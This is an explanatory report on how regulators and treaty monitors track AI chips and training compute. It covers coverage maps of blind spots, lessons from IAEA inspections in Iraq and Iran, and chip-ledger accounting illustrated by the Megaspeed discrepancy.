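# How Much AI Compute and Development Monitoring Systems Detect, and How to Find What They Miss

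## What is monitored today, and what coverage means

AI compute monitoring is the attempt by outsiders to learn how much computing power an AI company or a state's AI programme has and what it uses that power for. "AI compute" means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. Export-control agencies monitor compute to keep advanced chips from certain buyers, and regulators monitor it to find the models their rules cover. Treaty designers study it because nations are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues. All of these monitors see things that usually accompany AI development, such as a shipment of chips, a building with its own substation, or a form a developer has filed, rather than the development itself.

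### Why large training runs leave traces

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers using a very large body of data. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months. A few firms design those chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so the order records of a small number of companies cover most of the supply. The chips also need buildings, cooling, a great deal of electricity, and staff, who might disclose the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for monitoring compute: it is detectable, because training requires power-hungry facilities; excludable, because a state can refuse someone the chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations.

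Data and algorithms are harder to detect than large-scale compute because they take up little physical space; a training method fits on a memory stick. Large-scale electricity use is easier to detect, but electricity has too many uses besides AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose to account for AI compute rather than power or code, and expect this to be less intrusive. However, compute is harder to detect at smaller scales. Their scheme excludes small-scale use because policing it could require monitoring small installations and even consumer hardware, though they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at small scale.

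Computation is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic operation, and a training run's size is the total FLOP it uses. Hardware capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. A mixed stock of chips that could together do the work of 5,000 H100s, for example, counts as 5,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 290 days to reach 10^26, the two figures that matter most in current law.

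A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, and it may contain several clusters. Baker and colleagues use "cluster" more broadly, to include chips at many locations under one owner's control. Under the narrower definition, those scattered chips are not a cluster, though their owner may still use them.

A channel is one source of information that a monitor relies on. Wasil and colleagues list ten and sort them by whose consent they need. A state can use five of them without another state's consent: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the agreement of the state under suspicion. Chips that report their own location, or report a prohibited use, need rules about how manufacturers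 build them.

### Undeclared use and undeclared sites

Most schemes begin with declarations, which are reports from the owners and users of compute to the monitoring body. An operator can defeat them by running an unreported job in a declared data centre, or by keeping a data centre or a scattered collection of chips that the monitoring body doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and they require quite different work. At a known site, the monitoring body has an address, a power connection and a chip count, and must establish whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. If the site is unknown, it must find the chips before it can make that comparison.

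A monitor can know about a data centre and still have the wrong chip count for it, because the operator may have left a cluster there off the list. Baker and colleagues classify such clusters as undeclared.

"Undeclared" also differs from "unauthorised", the word that Wasil and colleagues use for the violations they want to catch. A developer can file a false report, or it can openly report a training run that breaks a limit and hope that nobody compares the report with the limit. More sensors at the site will not help in the second case, because the monitor already has the evidence.

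Baker and colleagues take a regime's overall chance of detection to be roughly that of its weakest part, because someone hiding a violation will pick the route least likely to be discovered. If a monitoring body would catch 90 per cent of undeclared jobs in known data centres but only 20 per cent of undeclared data centres, its overall chance of detection would be about 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues allow for exceptions. A secret data centre may cost so much that the evader prefers the riskier route, or the evader may split the violation between the two. They suggest guarding against such splitting by setting the threshold for each part at half the level that matters overall.

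### Coverage and detection probability

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity, weighted by compute, that at least one channel can register. A monitor that can register nine out of ten data centres, but not the one that holds most of the chips, has low coverage even though it registers 90 per cent of the sites. A blind spot is a kind of activity that no channel in use can register. Coverage differs from detection probability, which is the chance that the monitor notices a given violation, and recognises it as one, within a stated time.

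Coverage can be high even when the chance of detection is low. Consider a hypothetical country with 100,000 H100e of AI chips. Nineteen data centres hold 5,000 H100e each and send hourly power readings to a monitoring office, while the remaining 5,000 H100e are in laboratories and small firms that send nothing. Coverage is therefore 95 per cent. But the office has only one analyst, who each month picks one data centre at random and reads that month's record. If an operator runs an undeclared training job at one of the nineteen data centres for three months, and the analyst has a two-in-three chance of recognising it in each relevant monthly record, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − (2/3)/19)^3, or about 10 per cent, even though the office has the evidence on file throughout.

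If the office reads all nineteen records every month, the chance becomes 1 − (1/3)^3, or about 96 per cent, with no new sensor and no change in coverage. That figure is somewhat too high, because a disguise that fools the analyst one month will probably fool her the next.

The definition includes a stated time because runs are getting shorter relative to their size. By the arithmetic above, a 10^25 FLOP run takes 29 days on 10,000 H100e but three days on 100,000, and Baker and colleagues put frontier development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. An office that reads its records at the end of each month may recognise a three-day run but be weeks too late to stop it.

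Each channel also has a detection floor, the smallest activity that can be distinguished from ordinary background. At a data centre drawing 100 megawatts, a power meter accurate to within 3 per cent has a margin of error of 3 megawatts, enough to run roughly two thousand H100s with their servers and cooling. At a 10-megawatt site, the same meter's margin would cover only about two hundred. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, one-twentieth of the margin of error at the larger site.

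A monitor can lower the floor by reacting to fainter signals, but it will then raise more false alarms by mistaking lawful activity for violations. If the invented office wrongly flags one lawful record in twenty, reading all nineteen every month produces about eleven false alarms a year, against perhaps one real violation. An analyst who has investigated eleven alarms that turned out to be climate simulations may well dismiss the twelfth without checking it. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a real scheme. Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and finds no published study that measures how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

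### Who watches what in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave this threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, had reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or of knowing that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission may also designate a model that it has learned of in another way. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also cover models a company never releases, which are the models outsiders have the least information about.

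The Commission's AI Office gained power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq lists the subjects as safety and security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release, copyright and training data, but does not mention training compute. If the answers fall short, the Office can evaluate the model itself, but only if it already knows the model exists. Mätzler also reports a new whistleblower tool, which lets people contact the Office without going through the developer's management.

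California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Moses finds no California law that requires developers to undergo audits, though in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

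The US federal government has moved the other way. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. It also covered clusters with fast enough networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, now before the House, would use a threshold of 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing their own rules on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors wants state laws that are more protective to survive. As of late November, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute,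 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

US export controls apply to hardware, not training runs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance limits to define the restricted chips. Ansari, writing in April 2026 with the controls still in place, says they rest on the assumption that someone can verify the end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted party from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. The controls do not provide a way to do any of these things.

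Outside government, the research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute. Baker and colleagues use its data to define "large-scale", and Tech Jack Solutions, a site for compliance staff, uses the database to count the models above the EU threshold. Epoch AI cannot compel anyone to open their records, so when a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI has to estimate the figures from outside.

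Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers, under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release. Ansari compares the EU, US and British approaches and finds that all three rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none includes an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding unreported runs. The legal thresholds determine which activity is relevant, but they are not detection floors, because neither the EU nor California has an instrument that detects when a training run passes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

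No international inspection system for AI compute exists. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material, but Ansari judged in April 2026 that the AI equivalents were still concepts or in early negotiation. Much of the literature therefore studies systems that nobody has built. Baker and colleagues drew their six layers of verification from earlier research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and they expect that evaders could get around the hardware-based layers until much more engineering is done. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that can meter their own use, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

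## Mapping the blind spots before relying on a system

To find a system's blind spots, a monitor can draw a coverage map. This is a table with a row for each route to the activity of concern and a column for each of the monitor's channels. Each cell records whether a developer taking that route would produce anything that channel could detect.

The map has to start from one specific activity. Suppose the concern is an undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 H100e for about 290 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so this run would need about 13 megawatts. A monitor worried about the military use of finished models would need a different map, and Wasil and colleagues leave that kind of violation to future work.

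### Listing the routes and the signals

The first step is to list every way a developer could use that much compute without declaring it. It could buy chips openly and install them in an undeclared building. It could use diverted chips, which a permitted buyer has passed on to someone else, or chips from a domestic factory. It could also rent the capacity from a cloud provider, run the job in a declared data centre under another job's name, or spread it over many small sites. A developer might combine these, for example by renting half the capacity and using diverted chips for the rest.

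The second step is to write down what each channel needs to detect anything. The ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe are a good starting list. The right-hand column below draws on the weaknesses they report for each method.

| Method | Signal it needs | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Heat, cooling plant or construction that is visible from above | The building stands above ground and looks like a data centre |
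| Whistleblowers | A person who knows and can reach the monitor | Enough people know, and one of them will talk |
| Energy monitoring | Power use too high for a site's stated purpose | The monitor can get the records, and no other industry explains them |
| Customs data | A border record of chips or key parts | The country does not make its own |
| Financial intelligence | A large or unusual payment | The buyer named in the payment is the real one |
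| Data-centre inspections | Hardware or logs that differ from the declaration | The host state lets inspectors in before anyone can move things |
| Chip-factory inspections | Output above the declared total | Inspectors know about every factory |
| AI developer inspections | Code, records or answers that do not fit | The work takes place at a registered developer |
| Chip location tracking | A chip's report of where it is | The chip is new enough to have the feature, and nobody has altered it |
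| Chip-based reporting | A chip's report of a forbidden use | The chip's built-in software is intact |

The inventory dates from August 2024. Wasil and colleagues compiled it from the literature and informal interviews, and they warn that it is not systematic. Their appendix has twelve entries because it adds national intelligence services and splits chip-based reporting in two. Later work has added to the list. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use inside the data centre, and interviews with staff. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* extends energy monitoring to off-grid generators. A monitor drawing a map now should include columns for these additions.

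### Filling in the cells

The third step is to mark each pair of route and channel as "must", "may" or "needn't". "Must" means that nobody can complete the route without producing the signal. "May" means that the usual way of completing the route produces the signal, but another way avoids it. "Needn't" means that a developer can complete the route without producing the signal, even without trying to hide anything.

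The map below is filled in for the 10^26 FLOP run, with six of the ten methods as channels. The first three rows assume the chips end up together in one undeclared building. The verdicts come from reasoning about each channel, not from tests.

| Route | Customs data | Factory inspections | Satellites | Energy monitoring | Data-centre inspections | Whistle-blowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought chips | Must | Needn't | May | May | Needn't | May |
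| Diverted chips | May | Needn't | May | May | Needn't | May |
| Home-made chips | Needn't | May | May | May | Needn't | May |
| Rented cloud | Needn't | Needn't | Needn't | Needn't | May | May |
| Hidden use of a declared site | Needn't | Needn't | Needn't | May | May | May |
| Many small sites | May | Needn't | Needn't | Needn't | Needn't | May |

In the top row, a developer openly imports 10,000 H100e, which must leave a customs record. An inspection of the factory need not find anything, because the factory declared its output correctly. The new building may show up on satellite images and in grid records. Routine inspectors would not visit it, because it is not on their list of declared data centres, but a member of staff may disclose it.

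The row for rented cloud capacity has fewer entries. The provider imported its chips lawfully, declared its buildings and draws the expected amount of power, so four of the six channels may detect nothing. An inspector at the provider's data centre may find the job if the chips keep activity logs, and an employee of the provider or the customer may report it. The provider's record of who rented what would be the most direct evidence, but none of the ten methods covers it. A monitor that assumed the list of methods was complete would overlook both this gap and the possibility of using rental records to detect the job.

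Only one of the thirty-six cells is a "must", and even a signal that must appear can go unread. Every cell in the whistleblower column is a "may", which makes the column look more dependable than it is. According to Baker and colleagues, the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. The same few loyal people could defeat that channel on all six routes.

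The fourth step is to write down the assumption behind each mark and the observation that would overturn it. The "must" in the top row depends on importers describing their goods correctly, which the monitor can check against the exporting country's records of the same shipments. The monitor can leave out the third row for now if the country has no advanced chip factory, but the arrival of an advanced lithography machine would overturn that assumption. Wasil and colleagues note that the newest chips require lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so an inspector who finds one can tell roughly what the plant can make. Each assumption needs a named person to check it and a date for the next check.

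### Why the gaps are predictable

These gaps exist even when the instruments work correctly, because the instruments measure only by-products of AI development. A customs database records border crossings, so it misses chips from a domestic factory. An infrared satellite records heat from a provider's roof, which is much the same whether the customer is training a declared model or an undeclared one.

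An auditor can therefore predict a channel's failures before anyone installs it. The channel has a blind spot if the activity can go ahead without producing the by-product it measures, and it will raise false alarms if something else can produce that by-product, as happens when a power meter's readings don't distinguish training from climate simulation.

Some by-products are harder to eliminate than others. No operator can stop chips from turning electricity into heat, whereas a purchase order or a named buyer can be avoided by changing the paperwork. But even the physical channels usually measure activity indirectly. A utility's records, for example, cover only the electricity it sells, and a site with its own generator can use much more.

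### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA in Iraq is the best-documented case of a monitor with this kind of blind spot. Iraq had been party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons since 1969. Under its safeguards agreement, it declared its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors checked them. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) gives an account from the inspectors' side. Thorne led one of the missions after the 1991 Gulf War.

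Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information. National governments had what little further information existed.

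In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that was usable for nuclear weapons, and gave the IAEA the power to inspect known and suspected sites. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. In a second, nine days later, it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about. The first inspection team, of 35 people, arrived in May and found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. Some showed signs of further wrecking after the bombing, with debris from elsewhere scattered over the traces.

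The most useful clue came from Tarmiya, a site that Iraq said made transformers. The team noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted that use. Intelligence that arrived after the team left pointed to a programme for enriching uranium in calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets. Experts who had worked on the American calutrons of the 1940s studied the team's photographs of the buildings and identified Tarmiya as part of that programme.

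The second team looked for the magnets. Guards kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. When the team arrived unannounced at another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of it was imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser.

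Even that declaration was partly wrong. Iraq maintained that its work on centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium, had taken place at Tuwaitha. A later IAEA report confirmed the agency's long-held belief that the work had taken place at Rashdiya, in Baghdad's northern suburbs.

Iraq had thus evaded inspectors in both of the ways that Baker and colleagues describe for AI, by doing undeclared work at a site the inspectors already visited and by running undeclared sites elsewhere. The inspectors could have checked the declared reactors perfectly and still missed the programme. Exposing it took a lost war, a Security Council mandate and other countries' intelligence, so the case does not show how long ordinary inspections would have needed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that safeguards centred on declared facilities repeatedly missed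 undeclared ones, although every weapons programme concerned came to light or ended before it produced a weapon.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The discoveries in Iraq changed what the IAEA set out to verify. By 1995 its board wanted safeguards that tested whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. Completeness is much harder to verify, because inspectors can check what a state has declared but have no obvious place to look for what it left out.

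In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a state's safeguards agreement that is binding once adopted. According to an IAEA summary, the state must report on every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also enter any building on a nuclear site, which would have given them access to the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. They usually have to give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already at the site for another inspection, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). They may also take environmental samples outside declared locations, though NTI, a Washington non-proliferation group, notes that sampling across a wide area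 needs the board's approval.

Baker knows of no major failure of safeguards under the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because there have been few known attempts to evade them and a successful one would have gone unnoticed.

The protocol also affects how much the IAEA is prepared to conclude. For 2024, the IAEA reported that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and that 137 of these also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, meaning that it had found no sign of anything undeclared. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because its evaluation was unfinished. It was also limited to declared material for 31 states without the protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened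 across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA's report for 2025 again reached the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to a June statement by the EU (2026). An AI monitor could likewise state separately, for each country, what it concludes about declared compute and what it can say about undeclared compute.

### Acquisition path analysis

The IAEA now plans its work in each state using acquisition path analysis, a method that closely resembles a coverage map. It lists the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon and breaks each into steps. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) works through an example for a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. On one path, the state diverts uranium from the plant and makes it into targets at an undeclared facility.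 It then irradiates the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium and separates the plutonium at another undeclared facility. The IAEA sets an objective for each of these four steps, such as detecting misuse of the reactor, and only then chooses the inspections and other measures to meet it.

The IAEA adopted this order after trying a worse one in the 1980s, when it also analysed how a state might divert material but started from facilities already under safeguards. The resulting rulebook listed the activities inspectors had to carry out but not the objectives behind them, and inspectors came to concentrate on completing the list. An AI regulator that counts the reports it receives or the sites it visits runs the same risk.

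A compute path can mix declared and undeclared steps in the same way. Suppose a developer reports several thousand chips as scrapped, installs them in an undeclared building, trains a model there and serves it to customers from its declared data centre. The monitor's objectives would be to confirm that the chips were scrapped, find the building, detect the training and check where the finished model came from. Baker and colleagues include the last objective in their scheme, as a test of whether a developer produced a model in the way it claims. That test could expose the run even if the monitor had failed to meet the first three objectives.

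A longer path gives the monitor more chances to detect it. If the chance of detection is the same at each step and independent of the other steps, the monitor needs about a 44 per cent chance per step to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a four-step path, because 1 − (1 − 0.44)^4 is about 0.90. For a two-step path, such as renting cloud capacity and running the job, it needs about 68 per cent per step. These figures are optimistic, since a developer that deceives the monitor at one step has probably prepared for the next.

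IAEA staff now have software for setting such targets. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes a coverage goal for each path and sets performance targets for detecting its steps. The tool then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet those targets. By the end of 2022, the IAEA had drawn up safeguards approaches based on path analysis for 133 states, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

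The analysis does not include a judgement about whether a state intends to take any of the paths. An AI monitor would do well to follow the same rule, because it can show countries a map of what each is technically able to do, but would probably have to keep a ranking of suspects secret.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. They can also reveal nuclear work long after it has stopped. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that in May 2025 the agency was still demanding an explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places in Iran, which it judged to be part of a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Chips emit no radiation and leave no residue, so an inspector who arrives after they have been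 removed will find at most an oversized power supply and some cooling equipment, like the clues found at Tarmiya.

AI chips also differ from nuclear material in who owns them. A safeguards agreement obliges a state to account for all the nuclear material in its territory, and states already license the few firms that handle it. Most AI chips belong to private companies that sell, lease and pool them under ordinary contracts, often across borders, and perhaps no government has a full list of them. The records a monitor needs could be held by a cloud provider in a country that has not signed a monitoring agreement.

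Chips also become outdated quickly, unlike plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the performance of AI chips per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a building with the same 13-megawatt supply could do roughly ten times as much computing after five years of upgrades. A requirement that depends on the size of the building can therefore stop applying even if nobody hides anything. Ageing does help the monitor in one respect, because a hidden stock of chips loses relative value every year, although any model trained on those chips remains and is easy to copy.

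Baker nevertheless thinks the nuclear record offers some hope for AI. He expects that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying rules through AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, though he concedes that states are currently less willing to accept the burdens. He adds that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to close gaps quickly. Those running such a system could use an accurate map of its blind spots to decide where to expand it first.

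### How a map goes wrong

The most obvious error is to list only the routes the mapmaker already has in mind. The first team to go to Iraq set out partly to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. Iraq did have one, but the larger discovery was the calutrons, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Thorne objects to calling it obsolete, because computers and accelerator technology had improved enormously since then and Iraq did not have to worry about economy. He advises against discounting any possibility. A compute map that assumes all training takes place in one building, on the newest chips, would miss training that is spread across several sites or uses older chips.

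No list of routes will be complete, but a monitor can make omissions less likely. Wasil and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one group thinks of ways to hide a training run or a data centre, another works out which methods would catch it, and the first group then tries again. People who designed or sold a channel should not fill in its column. The map should also have a row for "anything else", and somebody should be responsible for following up observations that fit no known route. For example, nobody had listed calutrons as a route, and Tarmiya was noticed because its power supply made no sense for a transformer factory.

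The other common error is to count a channel as working because it exists on paper. In 2020, a map of monitoring in Iran could correctly have included the wider access that the Additional Protocol gave the IAEA. Iran stopped implementing the protocol on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). By March 2026, Iran was also not fully implementing its basic safeguards agreement, although the agreement had remained in force throughout. The IAEA (2026) told its board that Iran still let inspectors into facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, but otherwise supplied neither the reports nor the access that the agreement required. According to the EU, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

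For each column, a monitor should therefore record the last date on which the channel delivered information that somebody read, and leave the column blank if there is no such date. On the map above, this rule empties the columns for factory and data-centre inspections, because no international body yet carries out either for AI compute. That removes the only channel that covers production of domestically made chips. Only power records and whistleblowers could still reveal hidden use of a declared site. For rented cloud capacity, the only remaining "may" is for whistleblowers.

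## Counting chips from factory to data centre

A monitor can count AI chips without inspectors in factories or data centres, because sellers, customs offices and owners already keep records of them. It can combine these records into a chip ledger, a running account of how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. If the ledger does not balance, the missing chips may be somewhere the monitor doesn't know about.

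### Why start with chips rather than buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres. It gives four reasons. Hidden data centres may be hard to find. Distributed training will increasingly let developers train one model across many modest buildings instead of in one large one. Chips are more directly tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement would regulate. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

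Few companies make AI chips, but many handle them after they leave the factory. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server assemblers and cloud providers rather than directly to users, and individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned* explains. Even an exact factory record may not show who is really buying the chips. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

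The argument for counting chips is strongest when they cross a border between firms that keep accounts. A building that holds 10,000 H100s may look like any other industrial site, but the chips cost about $250 million, judging by one case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A purchase of that size normally leaves records with the maker, the assembler, the customs office and the bank. The argument is weakest for a country that makes its own chips and admits no inspectors, because the monitor has no production figure to start from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends watching both chips and buildings. Even a monitor who keeps a ledger of chips has to check the buildings to confirm that the chips arrived.

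### Keeping the ledger

For each owner, the monitor works out how many chips should be installed and compares that figure with a count:

expected stock = opening stock + purchases − resales − scrapped chips − chips in storage or transit

The expected stock minus the number counted is the unexplained difference. Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation and call the result "material unaccounted for".

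The count starts with production, and a regulator with legal powers could ask the factories how many working chips of each type they delivered. Outsiders usually have to estimate the number from financial data. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's earnings, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. For the AI developer xAI, it uses data centre capacity. About half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 came from five companies, so this method can cover much of the market.

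Dividing a company's chip revenue by an assumed average price is too imprecise to reveal a diversion. Suppose a company sells $34 billion worth of chips and an analyst assumes an average price of $34,000. The analyst would estimate that it sold 1 million chips. If the true average price is 10 per cent higher, the company sold only about 909,000. That error of about 91,000 chips is large enough to hide any smuggling operation that prosecutors have described so far.

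The monitor therefore needs a record of each chip to match production to sales. Each registry entry should give the chip's identity and type, its owner and the owner's parent company, its site, its condition, and the date and method of the last check. Both seller and buyer should report every transfer, so that the monitor can spot any that only one of them reported.

A case from November 2026 shows why the resales matter. Bloomberg found a serial number in Chinese loan documents for a server rack containing 72 Nvidia chips. The documents placed the rack in a Shanghai data centre, and exporting it to China without a US licence was illegal. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the rack. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had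 traced the equipment to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name, and that it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai (Business Standard, *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer*). Gigabyte's records covered only the first sale. A registry of later transfers would at least have shown investigators whom to ask next, and they would not have needed a lender to publish a serial number.

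An inspector can match sales to installed stock by checking a random sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips listed for a site are missing, a sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.9^30 is about 0.96. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance. The inspector must pick the sample from the ledger and ask the operator to produce each chip, because a sample picked from the racks cannot include missing chips.

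### The Megaspeed discrepancy

For example, the chip counts for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, do not add up. The counts come from Bloomberg's reporting in December 2025, which Epoch AI quotes, and cover GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

| Entry | GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs data |
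| Catalogued at Megaspeed's sites | About 86,000 | Servers and racks that Nvidia recorded, converted into GPUs |
| Unexplained | About 50,000, or 37 per cent of imports | Subtraction |

This is press reporting rather than a court finding, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The difference would still matter to anyone watching for undeclared training. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, because most appear to be Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. If all of them worked together, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 26 days.

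Before treating the difference as evidence of diversion, an auditor should try to rule out innocent explanations. If any of them is true, someone should have a record that supports it.

| Innocent explanation | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in transit, or in storage waiting for power | Shipping and warehouse records, followed by a second count |
| Nvidia did not visit every site | A full list of sites, checked against leases and power contracts |
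| The customs data include some chips twice, for example after a move between Malaysia and Indonesia | Serial numbers from both countries' import records |
| The two totals use different units, such as servers, GPUs or the separate pieces of silicon inside a GPU | Model numbers and quantities on the invoices |
| Megaspeed lawfully resold the chips or returned them as faulty | The new owner's or the manufacturer's record of receiving them |

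Storage and transit could explain only part of the difference. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, according to Crypto News Navigator, although another batch arrived the month before. Nvidia's visitors had seen only a few thousand Blackwells. Six months is a long time to leave such expensive equipment idle, but a delayed power connection could explain it. The public figures are not enough to confirm or rule out any of the other four explanations. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

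The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in a joint statement in November 2026, but the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist later that month.

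Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own block list in June 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation that Korea JoongAng Daily summarises in *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. A ledger that records only the buyer's name will miss this kind of sale, so it must also link subsidiaries to their parent companies. The import total in the table is also out of date, because some of these shipments came after November 2025.

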